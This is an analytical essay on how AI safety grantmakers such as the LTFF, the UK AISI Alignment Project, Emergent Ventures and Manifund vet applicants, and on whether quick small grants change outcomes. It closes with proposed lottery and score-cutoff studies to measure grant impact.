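In early 2021 the LTFF did much of what critics of light vetting ask for. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants worth $1.65 million, which up to six managers scored. Evan Hubinger had been working with one applicant, Adam Shimi, so he stayed out of the vote and final discussion on Shimi's $60,000 grant. The managers then published their reasons, often at length and including their doubts. Gleave noted, for example, that other researchers had cited Shimi's earlier work in computing only six times. Grantees saw the reports before publication, and some asked for anonymity.

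The fund could not keep this up as it grew. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and grants from 34 to 263. Most managers had other jobs and gave the fund between three and ten hours a week. Its departing chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023) that a single manager now evaluated most applications and she took a second look. Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of applicants waited more than 29 days. The mean wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days, raised by a few very long waits. She felt the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". It had come close to having one person decide each grant, but it was still slower than a grantmaker who decides alone.

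The LTFF also published less about its grants. abergal stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications, and she let some grantees stay out of the public database. About 11% of the money recommended in those 16 months went to undisclosed grants. She defended both decisions by saying that making more good grants mattered more to her than explaining them, and that privacy attracted better applicants. Even when it published the most, the LTFF seldom gave public reasons for refusals, which might have humiliated applicants or exposed private information.

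In 2026 the managers decided to close the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons, including better uses of their time. One reason that bears directly on accountability is that many of the grants that most excited the fund's leader were legally awkward or risky for the reputation of its host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. These grants, which included funding for individuals and for work close to policy, took up so much time that the leader began to consider only what the host could easily handle. The leader thought the host's caution was reasonable, but it discouraged the unusual projects that small funders exist to support. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has full-time staff and plans quarterly public reports. EA Funds has also promised quick replies, but will not specify a response time in days until it is confident of meeting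 it.

The Alignment Project has a more formal process. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that includes Halcyon Futures, Mike McCormick's organisation. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants worked with the institute on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. The institute announced 60 awards before the summer of 2026, by which time the fund had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

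About one applicant in eight got through the first stage, and about six in ten of those won. Most applicants were therefore rejected before they had to write a full proposal, which sensibly saved effort. But the wait would be hard for someone with no salary. The three projects that the institute chose to describe are led by professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford and by a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. People like these can usually keep working while they wait for a decision.

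Checking also takes up applicants' time, which funders easily overlook because it isn't their own. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a one-year fellowship for which 300 people each spend a day applying. Together they spend more working days than the fellowship pays for. The Alignment Project is large enough to avoid this problem. If 800 teams each spent three days on an application, they would use about ten working years, while £27 million would pay for 270 years of research at £100,000 a year. Small grants lack that margin. If ten people each spend three days applying for one $10,000 grant, they use 30 days to win money that pays for 25 days at $400 a day.

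### Paying for results

Somebody has to read every application, whether one person or a committee decides, and the work grows with the number of grants. One proposal for the money expected from AI company shareholders is to pay for results instead. The funder describes an outcome and promises a sum to whoever achieves it, so it doesn't have to guess who will succeed.

The best-known example is the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed spacecraft to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams together spent more than $100 million before one won in 2004. Another method is an advance market commitment, in which donors promise to help buy a product if someone develops it. Governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. For AI safety, the proposal includes bounties of $50,000 to $500,000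 for specific work, such as reproducing a paper's central claim or building a working benchmark, alongside a much larger prize.

Prizes remove much of the need to judge character and credentials in advance, and someone with no contacts can win. They also stop people from living on grants without producing anything. But the funder must define success in advance, which is difficult in a young field, and must pay experts to verify the entries. AI safety has few goals as clear as reaching space twice, and a badly chosen target would reward work that meets the rules without making anyone safer. Some prizes also go unclaimed, as the Google Lunar XPRIZE did, and the teams that entered lose what they spent.

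Companies and universities can risk that loss more easily than a 19-year-old. A newcomer without savings cannot work for a year hoping for a bounty, so paying only for results would shut out many of the people Cowen tries to reach, unless somebody first gave them a few thousand dollars to live on.

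## What the record of small grants in AI shows

The record of past grants could settle much of this disagreement if it showed whether quick funders find people who go on to do important work, whether the money changes what those people do, and how often it is wasted.

### AI safety among Cowen's winners

Very few of Cowen's awards are for AI safety. In the directory Emergent Atlas, about 140 of the 1,082 entries come under AI and machine learning, and only four descriptions mention AI safety. The recipients are Marius Hobbhahn, a German doctoral student (2022); Ivan Zhang and the 16-year-old Kaavya Kumar (both 2024); and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress (2025). This is a rough count because the directory is incomplete and repeats some people. Including people who evaluate AI models or study AI policy would raise it, but even three times as many would be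 only about 1% of the total. Most of the other AI awards fund uses of the technology. In August 2026, for example, Cowen funded Jethro Elsden to study British regulation with AI, according to Marginal Revolution.

Some winners had less specific plans before they began working on AI safety or writing about AI. Gavin Leech was studying for a doctorate in AI when Cowen gave him general career support in September 2021. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, sixteenth cohort* listed chronic illness and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it, among his interests. Leech later co-wrote a review of AI safety research that newcomers use as a guide to the field.

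Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 19th cohort*, from April 2022, lists a grant to Dwarkesh Patel for "podcasting and general career support". Patel had a small podcast then and now interviews the heads of AI companies. The same post lists grants to Hobbhahn for AI safety and "writings on many other topics", and to Ben Smith of the University of Oregon for a project on reinforcement learning, which trains AI using rewards.

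Other winners were already well known. Zvi Mowshowitz had a large readership for his posts on Covid-19 before Cowen funded him in March 2022 to develop his career as an "idea generator and public intellectual" (Marginal Revolution, *Emergent Ventures winners, eighteenth cohort*). He now writes mostly about AI. In March 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 41st cohort* announced awards to Epoch AI, for AI safety and measurement, and to ARC Prize, which measures AI progress with puzzles. Both organisations were already operating and known in the field. These awards may have paid for good work, but they are not evidence that Cowen can spot unknown talent.

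The latest awards are too recent to judge. Anton Leicht won one for AI policy research in September 2025 (Marginal Revolution, *Emergent Ventures winners, 46th cohort*). The July 2026 winners listed on Marginal Revolution include Wilhelm Hedenskog, the 18-year-old working on AI evaluations, and Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel in Brussels, who want to prepare Europe for transformative AI.

Patel is probably the best evidence that Cowen can spot talent, but Cowen didn't fund him to work on AI. He didn't fund Leopold Aschenbrenner for AI work either. Aschenbrenner won his grant as a young economist, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Boy Wonder Leopold Aschenbrenner Blows Up His $45 Billion Situational Awareness Hedge Fund*. (That blog won an Emergent Ventures award in 2021.) He then worked at the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and at OpenAI, which fired him. Fortune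 (2025) reported that he wrote a widely read essay on AI and used its success to start a hedge fund. He has certainly influenced AI, though people who worry about the technology may disagree about whether he has made it safer.

Emergent Atlas doesn't list Aschenbrenner by name, and a search for awards that mention AI safety would miss him even if it did. But looking back for famous names overstates how much Cowen's selection mattered. He has funded more than a thousand ambitious people since 2018, many of them young and interested in technology, in years when many such people went into AI, so some grantees would have become prominent in the field however he had chosen them.

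### Marius Hobbhahn's two grants

Hobbhahn is the clearest case of Cowen funding a newcomer to AI safety who later did important work in the field. Cowen announced the award in April 2022. On 1 July the LTFF awarded Hobbhahn $30,103 for nine months of independent AI safety research alongside his doctorate in Tübingen, according to AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a page by the same grantmaking team. He published several papers and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, or secretly pursuing aims their developers don't want. Apollo launched in May 2023 with eight people. It now has about forty and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

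Cowen's light process found the right person here, but so did the LTFF. Its managers noted that Hobbhahn, though a newcomer, had already published good AI safety research on the Alignment Forum, a website for such work, and held a place in a highly selective German scholarship programme. Two funders chose him within about three months, which is reassuring about Cowen's judgement but weakens the idea that Cowen finds people whom more careful funders miss. The LTFF was not very strict by then either, since a single manager evaluated most applications.

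The effect of either grant is harder to establish. The LTFF would probably still have paid Hobbhahn if Cowen had turned him down, and without the LTFF's money he would still have had Cowen's award, whose size is not public, and his place on the doctoral programme. The LTFF grant was closer in time to Apollo's launch, because a nine-month stipend starting in July would have ended shortly before it.

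Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Hobbhahn had an 8% chance of founding something like Apollo with neither grant, 18% with only one and 20% with both. Together the grants would have added 12 percentage points, but removing either one would have lowered his chance by only two, because the other would have provided most of the same benefit. Each funder can therefore truthfully say that it backed Apollo's founder early, even if its grant made little difference given the other one.

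Apollo also needed much more money than either of them gave. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied $2 million before Manifund's regrantors added $335,000 in the second half of 2023. Manifund admits that this makes its own part less exciting. If all five funders counted Apollo as their success, a total of their successes would include it five times. Hobbhahn has since become one of Manifund's regrantors for 2025.

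### Manifund's reviews of its own grants

Unlike Cowen, Manifund has published doubts about some of its AI safety grants. In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Richardson, who had just joined Manifund, picked three favourite grants and three that fitted the programme poorly, but called these verdicts low-confidence. None of the six had failed outright. Richardson mostly objected that the three poor fits had gone to groups that could have raised the money elsewhere.

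The favourites received $189,200 in total. Four regrantors gave $143,200 to the researchers who then founded Timaeus; two gave $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology; and two gave $9,000 to Leech for the 2024 edition of his review. The poor fits received $550,000, nearly three times as much, and each had a single backer.

Aschenbrenner was one of those backers. As a Manifund regrantor, he gave Epoch AI $200,000 for a new test of AI models. Epoch already had money from larger funders, and it kept the details confidential, so other funders could learn little from the grant. Richardson also worried that the test might help companies train more capable models. Another regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, gave $250,000 to a publication of the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. He objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old and that an earlier grant would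 have been a fairer example.

The third poor fit was a $100,000 grant from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. Richardson feared that its leaders were too inexperienced to expand so fast. Gleave still supported the grant because few AI policy groups in the European Union had made progress and SaferAI could not take Coefficient's money.

Austin Chen observed that in all three cases, one extremely busy regrantor gave $100,000 or more to an established organisation with plenty of money. This pattern supports Cowen's preference for small grants to individuals. It gives less support to relying on a sole evaluator, since a second person might have questioned a grant to the regrantor's own organisation.

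Not all of the favourites were clear successes either. Leech's 2024 review received about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and Neel Nanda, one of its two backers, was less enthusiastic about the grant than Richardson. But after a Coefficient grantmaker read about the project in a Manifund post, Coefficient added $5,000.

Manifund looked back again in 2026, while it was raising money, and described only successes. Some are close to what advocates of small grants hope for. Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's time so that Long, instead of applying for jobs, could study whether AI systems might be conscious. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of an Anthropic model. Neuronpedia, which makes tools for interpretability research, got its first $2,500 from Manifund. Joseph Bloom, an independent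 researcher, got $25,000 for six months' work and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. But neither Long nor Bloom was a beginner. Becker considered Long one of the world's leading experts on AI consciousness, and Bloom had already worked independently for six months.

Manifund gave an early grant of $143,000 to Timaeus, which later merged with another group, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund's boldest claim is that its grant, if treated like shares in a start-up, would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. That would exceed the $5.2 million it had budgeted for regranting since the programme began.

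The calculation credits Manifund with its whole notional share of Timaeus, as if none of it would have existed otherwise. For this one grant to cover the $5.2 million, Manifund must have raised Timaeus's chance of success by at least 68 percentage points (5.2 ÷ 7.6), which seems far too high. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, and Timaeus's co-founder Jesse Hoogland credited Manifund with letting the work start months earlier. The size of a later grant also measures another funder's confidence in the research rather than how much safer the research has made anyone.

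Funders' claims to have come first also need checking. Manifund describes its 2023 grant as the first outside funding ChinaTalk received, but Emergent Atlas lists a 2019 Emergent Ventures award to ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, for explaining the rise of Chinese technology. Both could be correct if the 2019 money went to Schneider personally, but Emergent Ventures would still have found him four years before Manifund did.

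One regrantor tried to deal with this problem before making grants. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes looking for projects that were too small, too obscure or too politically awkward for other funders. The regrantor was wary of ideas so obvious that others would surely fund them, such as career-transition grants for International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. Under that rule, a doctoral student with a prestigious scholarship and a good record of AI safety posts might not have been a priority. Funders who follow the rule give up some likely successes so that the grants they do make have more effect.

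### What Fast Grants recipients said

The best-known figures on whether quick funding makes a difference come from Fast Grants, the Covid-19 programme Cowen founded in April 2020 with Patrick Collison of Stripe and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu. The three described the results in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021). Scientists could complete the application form in under half an hour, and the first winners received a decision within 48 hours.

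Fast Grants was quick, but it did not rely on a single evaluator or look for beginners. Applicants had to run their own lab or research programme and already be working on Covid-19. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, handled more than 6,000 applications. At least three reviewers read each successful application, and strong support from one or two was enough. The programme made more than 260 grants from about $50 million, which suggests an average of about $190,000. Much of the money went to scientists at the top twenty universities, which surprised the founders.

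The founders then asked recipients what the money had changed. Of the respondents, 64% said the work would not have happened without it, and another 32% said it had sped the work up by a few months. A 2021 Nature news report, *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science*, gave the first figure as 67% and the number of respondents as 80, about 30% of recipients.

If 64% of those 80 people gave that answer, that is 51 people. The share among all 260 recipients would be about 20% if everyone else had replied and disagreed, and about 89% if everyone else had agreed. The true share is probably well inside that range, but people who felt they owed the programme a great deal may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also had to guess what they would have done without the grant, and they had reason to give a favourable answer to a funder who might pay them again.

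The founders doubted the figure. They thought it quite possible that most recipients would have found the money eventually, and their best guess was that the grants had sped up some important work by perhaps six months, which is a large benefit in a pandemic. One grant went to a Yale team after Yale's own school of public health had failed to provide money in time. The team showed that saliva tests could work as well as swabs.

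The founders quickly funded a number of drug trials, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. Shahar Avin, a philosopher at Cambridge, speaking to Nature, questioned whether the projects would produce results as good as those from slower funding. The founders sent their survey only to people they had funded, so it can't be used to make that comparison.

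### The applicants nobody follows

Nobody can work out a failure rate from Cowen's lists, which don't record grant amounts or what became of the winners. The winners' short reports might help, but he doesn't publish those. Manifund has a public dashboard of all its regrants, so an outsider could at least count how many failed.

Counting failures also requires agreement on what a failure is. Asparouhova (2023), in *Early stage funding markets for science*, interviewed people who run and receive quick science grants. She found that the funders, like Cowen, expect most projects to fail and judge all their grants together. One administrator told her that a programme could succeed even if every project failed, provided the grantees did important work elsewhere. This standard may be sensible, but it lets a funder take credit for almost anything a grantee later does. Asparouhova, who won an Emergent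 Ventures award in 2022, was optimistic about such programmes but wrote that their long-term effects were unknown.

The most important gap in the record is what happened to the applicants whom funders refused. If 20 of every 100 winners go on to do something notable, but so do 20 of every 100 equally able applicants without a grant, then the grants made no difference. Cowen's applicants are unusual to begin with, since they read his blog or know a past winner, so comparing his winners with ordinary students would overstate the grants' effect. The fair comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed getting a grant.

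A funder could test whether its grants make a difference by scoring every applicant before deciding. Researchers would then follow those just above and just below the line, who should be much alike except for the grant. Cowen sorts paper applications into piles, so he would have to start recording scores. The LTFF's managers scored applications in 2021, and if the refused applicants' scores survive, researchers could now look up what happened to those who narrowly missed out. To protect applicants' privacy, they could publish totals without names.

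Drawing lots would give a clearer answer. The judge would accept the best applicants and refuse the worst as usual, then choose at random among the borderline ones. A funder who can't afford all the borderline applicants must refuse some of them anyway. Suppose that 30% of borderline applicants would be working in AI safety two years later without a grant and 50% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the funder would need about 95 people with grants and 95 without. At $10,000 each, the grants would cost $950,000, which Manifund could afford in a year or several smaller funders could share.

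Some of the losers would find money elsewhere, as Hobbhahn probably would have. The researchers should record this but keep them in the comparison, because a grant makes less difference when another funder would pay.

A lottery of this size could not test whether a few grants lead to something like Apollo. If a grant raised the chance of that from 1% to 2%, detecting the change would take about 2,300 people in each group, roughly twice as many as Emergent Ventures has funded in eight years. The lottery also would not measure the effect of grants on the applicants a judge is sure of, who may account for most of the value.

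Neither design compares light vetting with strict vetting. To do that, a quick judge and a careful panel would have to assess the same applications without seeing each other's decisions. The funder would then randomly select some of the applicants whom only one of them chose, fund those applicants, and follow both groups for several years, recording harm and misconduct as well as good work. A case like Hobbhahn's, where both funders said yes, can't show which method is better because both led to the same decision.
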